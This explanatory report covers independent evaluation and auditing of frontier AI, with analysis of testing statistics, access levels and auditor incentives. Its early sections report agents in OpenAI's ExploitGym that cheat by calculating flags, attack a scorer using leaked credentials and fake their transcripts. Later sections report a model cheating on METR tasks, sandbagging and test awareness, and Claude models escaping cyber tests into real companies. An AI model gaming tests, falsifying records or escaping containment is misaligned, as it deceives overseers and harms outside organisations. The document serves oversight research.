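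OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of test tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, and one agent started leaving messages for the others by creating folders there. About 1,200 agents came to use this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

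Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. In their recorded reasoning, they assumed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so agents began looking for information about the scorer. One found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and about 700 later took part in the attack. METR believes that OpenAI had never turned on the check the agents were trying to get around, so the calculated flags would have passed.

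Some agents also tampered with the evidence. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contain faked entries, which show a different command from the one the agent ran. The fakes METR found were all small, obvious trials, but it can't rule out better ones that it missed.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not read them all in six days and had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Copies of the same model had made up the other 5 per cent or so of the agents. METR took no fee, but the analysis used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, equal to 8 per cent of the $5 million that METR wanted for a whole line of work for the year.

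The AI analysis missed a large amount of data for an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also failed to make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description. METR noticed no lies by GPT-5.6 Sol but isn't confident that it would have caught them.

The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. The article also points out that OpenAI supplied the tool and the funding and was the subject of the investigation. Using another developer's model would have reduced this overlap, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential transcripts. In response to the complaint about AI, METR says that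 people alone could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

The investigators checked whether they had the right data by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcripts that had produced them. They estimated that their agents accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, which supports the basic account of who was involved. METR's account of why the agents acted as they did is less secure because it relies more on summaries that nobody could fully verify.

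OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, whereas the private version had more than a hundred. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. But the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions.

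### Tests that reached real companies

The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own test, but outside testers have also lost control of models. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests that should have been sealed off, then got into outside organisations' real systems. Irregular ran several of the tests, and METR is now investigating the incidents.

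Suppose an engineer leaves one computer in the practice network described earlier connected to the internet by mistake, and the made-up company that owns the network happens to share its name with a real one. A model following its instructions could then find and attack the real company's servers as part of the exercise, and the tester might record this as a success.

Cyber testers often switch off a model's safeguards, as OpenAI did in the ExploitGym runs, and the containment of the test environment is then the main protection for people outside it. A careful tester would therefore try to break out of its own environment before putting a model inside, watch the runs as they happen, and be able to stop them at once. A licensing agency that looked only at how accurately a firm measures danger would overlook these precautions.

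A tester should also warn any company whose systems a model has entered. That duty could conflict with a contract that bars the tester from revealing confidential information without the developer's consent, since the warning may disclose what an unreleased model can do. Contracts could resolve this conflict in advance and specify who pays for the damage. The tester also has a reason to stay quiet if the breach may have been its own fault.

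### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. They could watch a model during training and question the staff who build it, instead of receiving it shortly before release. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence".

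The terms under negotiation were more restrictive at first. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text of reports.

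The companies feared that an embedded evaluator might carry secrets to a competitor. One measure under discussion would have had employees observe the evaluators at work, which would make it hard for staff to speak frankly. Another would have barred evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would be awkward for METR, which has investigated both companies, and would leave fewer people able to compare them.

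In a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators set out minimum conditions, including independent control over findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. METR separately proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes an arrangement with METR that meets several of these demands. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly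 without revealing what they cover.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

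SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. A new evaluator may well need to learn how to handle secrets, but under this arrangement it also has to please the company to get more access and publish more.

Faculty was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Anthropic will pay Faculty directly for the work, whereas the nonprofits in its planned pilots would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. The evaluators' letter objects to this kind of tie and says embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's own criteria require that an evaluator hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially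 or operationally. A company as large as Accenture could probably meet those criteria, since it could survive losing Anthropic's fees, but it would still have an interest in protecting the partnership.

By early November the embedded teams had published no findings of their own. McCandlish says METR's study of research speed is separate from the embedded programme and began well before it. OpenAI has named the four outside organisations mentioned earlier, but has not yet shown what they may publish when they find something serious.

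### Researchers without a contract

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so. Researchers without a contract avoid this, since they use the public version of a model like any other customer and no developer approves their reports. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told a workshop in October 2024 how researchers had got a model to reveal personal information from its training data and had stolen parts of another model in commercial use.

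Outside researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued for testing a model. For example, a researcher might send a chatbot 500 differently worded requests for help with a break-in to see how many it complies with. The researcher's account might look much like a criminal's, and the developer's terms of use may forbid both uses.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Developers would also protect these researchers' accounts, because a legal promise alone would be of little use to a researcher who loses access. They could, for example, let a trusted outside body such as a university approve researchers in advance, or offer an independent appeal against suspension.

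Software security has similar protections, and some companies pay outsiders who report flaws. Many speakers at the 2024 workshop organised by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Humane Intelligence wanted the same for AI, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Chowdhury warned there that AI is harder to test than ordinary software because its behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. For example, a researcher may report a prompt that gets past the safeguards in 3 of 100 attempts, and the developer may try it 20 times without getting past them.

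A safe harbour also wouldn't give researchers an unreleased model, a copy without safeguards, or the records that METR read at OpenAI. *Outsider Oversight*, the 2022 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and her co-authors that described the three types of audit, proposes a national system for reporting harm from AI, which would help auditors decide where to look. It also proposes an oversight board that would accredit auditors and help them get access. If the board had the power to grant access, an auditor could publish a harsh report without worrying that the developer wouldn't invite it back.

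## What can an outside tester establish about a frontier model?

If a model breaks into a practice network, the tester has shown that it can. A failed attempt shows much less, because a different method or another hundred attempts might have worked. Casper, Kolt and colleagues write in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee how a system will behave unless the tester makes further assumptions. But a tester who finds no harmful behavior can still estimate an upper limit on how often it occurs.

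### What 3,000 clean trials leave open

Let p be the chance that a model gives dangerous help in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

If a model's failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000.

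Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. A million similar requests would produce about 1,000 failures, and one person who tried 1,000 times would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. To rule out a rate above 1 in a million, a tester would need three million trials without a failure. Long tasks are even harder to test, because a tester can run each one only a few times. If a model did not break into a practice network in any of 50 runs, the tester could rule out only success rates above about 6 per cent.

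The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which is seldom true of real tests. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 tricks, each in 100 wordings. A model that refuses one wording of a trick will probably refuse the others. If all the wordings of a trick succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively run 30 trials, and as many as 10 per cent of similar tricks might work.

Test requests aren't typical of real use either. The bound covers only requests like those in the test, and a criminal will look for one that nobody tested. Casper and colleagues note that a model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers rely on rules of thumb about which ones matter. Some successful attacks are strings of apparent gibberish that a person would almost never think to try.

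A positive result is firmer evidence, but it can also mislead. A model may answer a hard biology question correctly because the question was in its training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of the 31 models they examined.

### Why tests can understate the danger

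A score depends on the tester's skill as well as the model's. Testers call drawing out everything a model can do "elicitation." In the practice network, a model might lose track of which machines it has searched and stop at the sixth. If the tester gives it a file for notes, the same model might reach the tenth. A tester who didn't think to add the file would underestimate what a resourceful criminal could do with the model.

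Good elicitation takes time. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build the software that helps a model with a task, or rerun failed tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

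Some models can also recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Such a model may follow rules during the test that it would break elsewhere. It may also do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Running more trials doesn't help, because if the model recognised the test in 3,000 trials without a failure, those trials put an upper limit only on its failure rate in tests. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rate of deception could have reflected either honesty or awareness of the test.

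METR (2026) met the same problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the test environment and sometimes cheated or concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse tendencies. It wrote that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A well-behaved model and one that hides its misbehaviour could produce the same results in an outside test. METR thinks telling them apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release does not provide.

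Even an accurate result can go out of date. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may change a model significantly during a 20-day evaluation. After release, the developer can change how the system behaves without changing the model's weights, by giving it a new tool, loosening a filter or sending some requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. If Larch, the hypothetical developer, lets its certified model run programs on customers' computers, the cyber firm's result may no longer apply.

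Testers can't repeat every test after each change, so METR has sometimes extended an earlier conclusion to a new model. It had judged that further small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain risks, including the automation of AI research. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concluded that it was one of these small improvements, because its measured ability fit the existing trend and METR saw no change in its design, training incentives, tools or access that would matter for those risks. This saves a lot of work, but an outside tester needs the developer's help to know what has changed.

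### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

A test can also be too easy. If a model completes every task, the tester learns only the minimum it can do. METR's software tests are now close to this point. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, they consist of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. From the results, METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Once a model can do most of the day-long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on a few of the hardest ones and on extrapolation beyond them.

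The result for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how METR scored cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

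| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all; the attempt is left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A tester could defend counting a cheating attempt as a failure, counting it as a success, or leaving it out. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, so counting a failure makes sense, but the model might have managed the task honestly if it had tried. Counting a success gives the model credit for getting the answer by any means, which may suit a tester worried about break-ins, although a bug in a test environment may have no equivalent in a real job. Leaving out the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. This is why the interval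 extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, three honest firms could examine the same runs and disagree about whether the model needed them. The firm that counted cheating as failure would put the time horizon below 50 hours, while the other two would put it above. A developer that knew each firm's scoring method could predict their results before choosing which to hire.

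An agency could fix the scoring rule in advance, but a common rule wouldn't make the number accurate. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and it believes that the prompts and exact task wording also affect how much a model cheats. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores from other tests, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The inference is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied those scores.

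### What deeper access adds

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the tester examine everything inside the model, including its weights, and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access provides information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as training data, documents and internal test results.

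With black-box access, a tester can establish that a model did something dangerous, or that it did not do so under the methods tried. Testers may get more access than the public does. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and showed it the model's raw reasoning, which can help a tester tell a refusal from an inability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the system and the same methods work on any model. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is hard to accept for a model that can recognise a test, since it might behave differently during one.

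Grey-box access can make rare behaviour much easier to find. For example, a model told to stop by its operator might have to choose between "stop" and "continue", and pick "continue" once in 10,000 times. A black-box tester would need about 30,000 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing this. A tester who can read the model's probabilities would see the 1-in-10,000 chance in the first trial. The advantage is smaller when the dangerous output is a long document, because the model could write the same advice in countless ways.

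Retraining can reveal abilities that safety training has only hidden. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. A biology tester could retrain Larch's model on a few hundred expert answers and then test it again. If the model still gave no useful help, the tester would have much better evidence that it lacked the ability, though retraining on more examples might still reveal it.

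A tester with white-box access can also calculate which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, instead of guessing. Researchers have found many of the gibberish attacks this way. Some attacks developed on models with public weights also worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret. A tester with only black-box access could therefore reuse attacks developed on other models, but would miss weaknesses specific to the model under test.

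Casper and colleagues hope that testers can eventually find evidence that a model lacks an ability by studying its internal workings. For example, to show that a model can't tailor its answers to a user's politics, a black-box tester can only collect cases in which it didn't. But if nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, a tester with white-box access would have a reason to think it couldn't. Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that such methods were imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remained an unsolved problem. For now, white-box access can reduce but not remove doubt about whether a model lacks an ability.

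Records and interviews can reveal things that a tester could not discover by querying the model. Training records can show whether the test questions leaked into the training data and how much of the data concerned dangerous biology. Interviews can show whether staff skipped a safety check. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR examined a survey about the use of Anthropic's model and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and its earlier research had shown that people give unreliable answers to similar surveys.

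Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of outside testing, each combining access to the model, information about it and time. They suggest that black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capability would call for grey-box access and more information. White-box access would suit cases where the decision to release the model depends on the result. The levels are meant to specify the "appropriate" access that the European code calls for but does not define.

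### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Developers can object that deeper access endangers their most valuable property. Charnock and colleagues agree there is some risk. A tester can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it returns. A leak of the weights would be worse, because whoever obtained them could run the model without its safeguards.

A tester can do most white-box work without taking a copy of the weights. The developer can keep them on its own servers and run the tester's calculations there, or bring the tester into a secure room on its premises. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in person. They also suggest that a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on what they know, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. They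 concede that remote access is difficult to design, because a system flexible enough for thorough testing may also give a tester enough information to reconstruct the model.

Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them might train on them, even by accident. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, tried to protect both sides' secrets with a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chips also produce a signed fingerprint of the software the computer is running. Both sides check this fingerprint before the developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the questions. If either side wants to hide part of its code, the enclave restricts that part to functions that can't send data out. The tester receives the aggregate results, and the enclave then shuts down.

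In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, tried an earlier version with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of biology data. In the new trial, Google and two nonprofits, AVERI and MLCommons, ran private safety questions on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private set of questions.

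The new trial is an advance, but it answers only part of the objection. The testers put questions to one of Google's smaller models, which requires only black-box access. A tester who received only aggregate scores might also miss the kind of cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. The secrecy holds only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together to break it. Google supplied both the model and the cloud, so the testers had to trust that the chip makers wouldn't help Google. An enclave also can't protect what an auditor learns in an interview, so developers still depend on contracts and redactions for that.

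### AVERI's assurance levels

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of frontier developers. It launched in January 2026 and has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Brundage and colleagues published a paper on frontier AI auditing at the launch, which proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. A high level doesn't mean the company did well, since an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor.

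| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor gets | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
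| 2: moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; records of decisions; interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release rules | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
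| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, the auditor largely takes the company's word. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, such as a statistical check that the model under audit is the one customers are using. This check could catch Larch if it gave the testing firms a more cautious version than the one it sold. Levels 3 and 4 are designed for a company that might lie. Lawfare reports that Brundage calls this possibility the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need level 4 to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety.

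Only level 1 was achievable when the paper appeared. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples of that level. They expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but were unsure of both dates. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic provides much of what level 2 requires, so level 2 now looks reachable at a developer that cooperates. That access falls short of level 3 because it excludes the design of the models.

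The levels mainly address whether an auditor can trust what a company says about itself, and do much less to address the limits of the tests. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even at level 3, the best available methods for making models behave as intended could have unknown weaknesses. An auditor could verify every run of GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks and still not know which estimate, 11 hours or 270, was closer to the truth.

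### Certifying a model and certifying a company

A testing firm can certify what one version of a model did with particular tools and safeguards in a stated number of attempts. Larch's cyber certificate therefore does not cover any other model that Larch's staff may be using.

A company's internal models may be more dangerous than its public ones. METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge. A tester with access only to the public models could not have established this.

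Brundage and colleagues describe other ways a sound test can mislead people about a company. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may still help with them when a larger program splits the work into steps. A developer may also secure its public service well but leave its stored weights poorly protected. For these reasons, they want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

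An auditor with enough access can certify that a company kept its promises. At Larch, the auditor could confirm that the version on sale is the one the cyber firm tested and that managers did not overrule a failed test. An auditor can also test the safeguards around a model, as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring systems. In October 2026 METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it ran with an employee of Redwood Research.

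Larch could keep every promise in its framework and still sell a dangerous model, because the tests it promised to run might be too easy. An auditor who checked only whether Larch followed its framework would have to report no problems. The auditor could also judge whether the tests were good enough, as METR did with the survey in Anthropic's report, but that judgment would be an expert opinion, and another qualified auditor might reasonably disagree.

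## Would testers paid by developers go easy on them?

The argument that they would is that the developer chooses its tester, a strict tester risks losing the client, and outsiders seldom notice when a tester is lenient. If so, a testing firm that wants to stay in business has a reason to be lenient even if nobody bribes it.

Most current plans let developers choose their testers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed testers. AI Frontiers says that under this and similar plans, developers would typically select and pay the testers.

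Strict testers may not lose clients. Larch, the hypothetical developer, doesn't want its model to cause a disaster, so its managers might value a cyber firm that found a real flaw. But Larch can pay one firm for frank private advice and another for the certificate. The conflict of interest is strongest for the report to the government, because that is the one that can delay a release.

Leniency is hard to notice because a tester can go easy on a developer without lying. It can stop attacking a model after two weeks when a third week of attacks might have succeeded, or call a borderline result a pass. Fortune (2026) points out that outsiders have no independent way to tell a frontier company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one, since the public sees only what the companies disclose. Outsiders will also struggle to tell whether a developer's tester was careful.

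### What a lenient report is worth

Suppose a cyber testing firm makes a profit of $2 million a year from Larch and has five years of work at stake. The firm finds that Larch's new model is unsafe. If it fails the model, there is a 50 per cent chance that Larch will take all of that work elsewhere. An honest report therefore costs the firm, on average:

0.5 × 5 years × $2 million a year = $5 million

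If the firm passes the model, it keeps the client but risks a penalty of $40 million if the agency finds out. Let q be the chance of detection. Leniency pays when the expected penalty is smaller than the expected cost of honesty:

q × $40 million < $5 million

If the penalty for a lenient report is eight times what the testing firm expects to gain from it, leniency is still profitable on average whenever the chance of being caught, q, is below 12.5 per cent. An agency that caught one lenient report in ten would therefore not deter the firm.

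The threshold depends on how much the client is worth to the firm. If Larch were worth $20 million a year, honesty would cost the firm $50 million, and leniency would pay even if detection were certain. This is a particular problem in AI because there are so few developers that one could easily provide much of a tester's income. The penalty also can't exceed what the firm has to lose. If a small firm would go bankrupt after losing $10 million, it gains from leniency unless the chance of detection is above 50 per cent.

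The calculation leaves out conscience, which may matter a lot among people who test models because they fear what the models could do. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, but it takes no payment for evaluations, and a firm that relied on Anthropic's fees to pay its staff might behave differently.

### Shopping among honest testers

Letting developers choose can do harm even when every tester is honest. Suppose each tester has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model because its attacks happen to miss the weakness. If Larch must use a single tester, an unsafe model gets a certificate 10 per cent of the time. If Larch may try up to five testers and stop at the first pass, and their mistakes are independent, the chance is:

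1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.41

The unsafe model now gets a certificate 41 per cent of the time, although no tester has lowered its standards. Choosing the most favourable of several verdicts in this way is called verdict shopping.

Repeated tries also make every certificate less informative. Suppose 20 of 100 models are unsafe and testers always pass the safe ones. With one test each, 82 models get certificates, of which about 2 are unsafe. With up to five tries each, 88 models get certificates, of which about 8 are unsafe. This raises the chance that a certified model is unsafe from about 2 per cent to about 9 per cent.

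The figure of 41 per cent assumes that testers make different mistakes. If they all used the same attacks and missed the same weaknesses, five tries would be no better than one. Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to invent different methods, which would make shopping more rewarding. The same variety would be an advantage if the model had to pass all five tests, since an unsafe model would then succeed only once in 100,000 attempts. (More safe models would also fail by mistake.)

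Skreta and Veldkamp (2008), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, offer a theory of the same problem in credit ratings. They quote Tom McGuire, a former head of the rating agency Moody's, who said a bank paid only if it got the rating it wanted and could otherwise try a competitor. In their theory, each agency forecasts an asset's value without bias, but issuers can shop among the forecasts.

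Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but the ratings became inflated only recently. Skreta and Veldkamp's explanation is that the assets became more complex. In AI testing, suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 30 per cent of attempts. If that rate is easy to measure, three testers might report 29, 30 and 31 per cent, and the developer gains almost nothing by choosing the lowest. If it is hard to measure, they might report 10, 30 and 50 per cent, and the developer can publish the 10 per cent figure even though the average is still right.

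Frontier models are hard to measure, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, so a developer could get a reassuring number even from an honest tester.

An agency could make this kind of shopping visible by requiring developers to register every test before it starts. A pass that followed four failures would then look much less reassuring. Larch could still get a second opinion if it thought a tester was wrong, or fix its model and ask for a retest, but the agency would see all the reports. A register would not stop a developer from asking testers about their methods beforehand and hiring the one whose method suited it.

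### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects testers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 Gujarat had required many highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited in three seasons each year, measured pollution and sent the regulator a report.

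The rules already required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could also decertify auditors for inaccurate reports, but it did little to check their work. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical plant in the study would have cost roughly $800. Given that gap, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

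The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat tests are called back-checks.
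- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the study, the researchers also had pollution remeasured at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. This let them compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

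Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. In the back-checks, 59 per cent did. Auditors mostly reported readings just below the limit, which would show compliance without attracting attention.

| System | Auditors' particle readings at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit | Back-check readings in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73 per cent | 19 per cent |
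| Reformed system | 39 per cent | 14 per cent |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, but readings still clustered just below the limit, which shows that some false reporting continued.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution when a plant had not hired it, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors. This is also evidence against the view, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to Bazerman, Loewenstein and other scholars, that auditors psychologically cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But the Gujarat auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. An evaluator who shares an office with a developer's staff for months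 may form much stronger ties.

Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the average effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely high readings in the comparison group. It falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1 per cent of readings, though they have good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

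The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities more than 70 per cent of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time, so a plant slightly over the limit risked little if an auditor reported its pollution honestly.

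The experiment is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their auditors can corrupt audits, and that a regulator can largely fix this within two years. It is weaker evidence about how lenient AI testers would be. A pollution reading is easy to make up and the fabrication leaves little trace, whereas a well-known AI testing firm could hardly invent three weeks of attacks without its staff knowing. The firm would more likely be lenient in judgement calls, such as how hard to push or what to count as a failure, which a back-check is much less likely to expose.

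### Car emissions tests in New York

The Gujarat experiment didn't vary how much competition auditors faced. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied whether garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They used data from 28 million car emissions tests at 11,423 licensed private facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010.

Earlier theoretical work gave reasons to expect this, including a 2012 model of credit ratings by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro. In that model, a monopoly can be better for society than two competitors because customers cannot threaten to go to another agency for a better rating.

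New York fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could win customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. A driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and repairs were worth far more to the garage than the test. A mechanic could pass a faulty car by, for example, erasing the fault codes from its computer shortly before the test.

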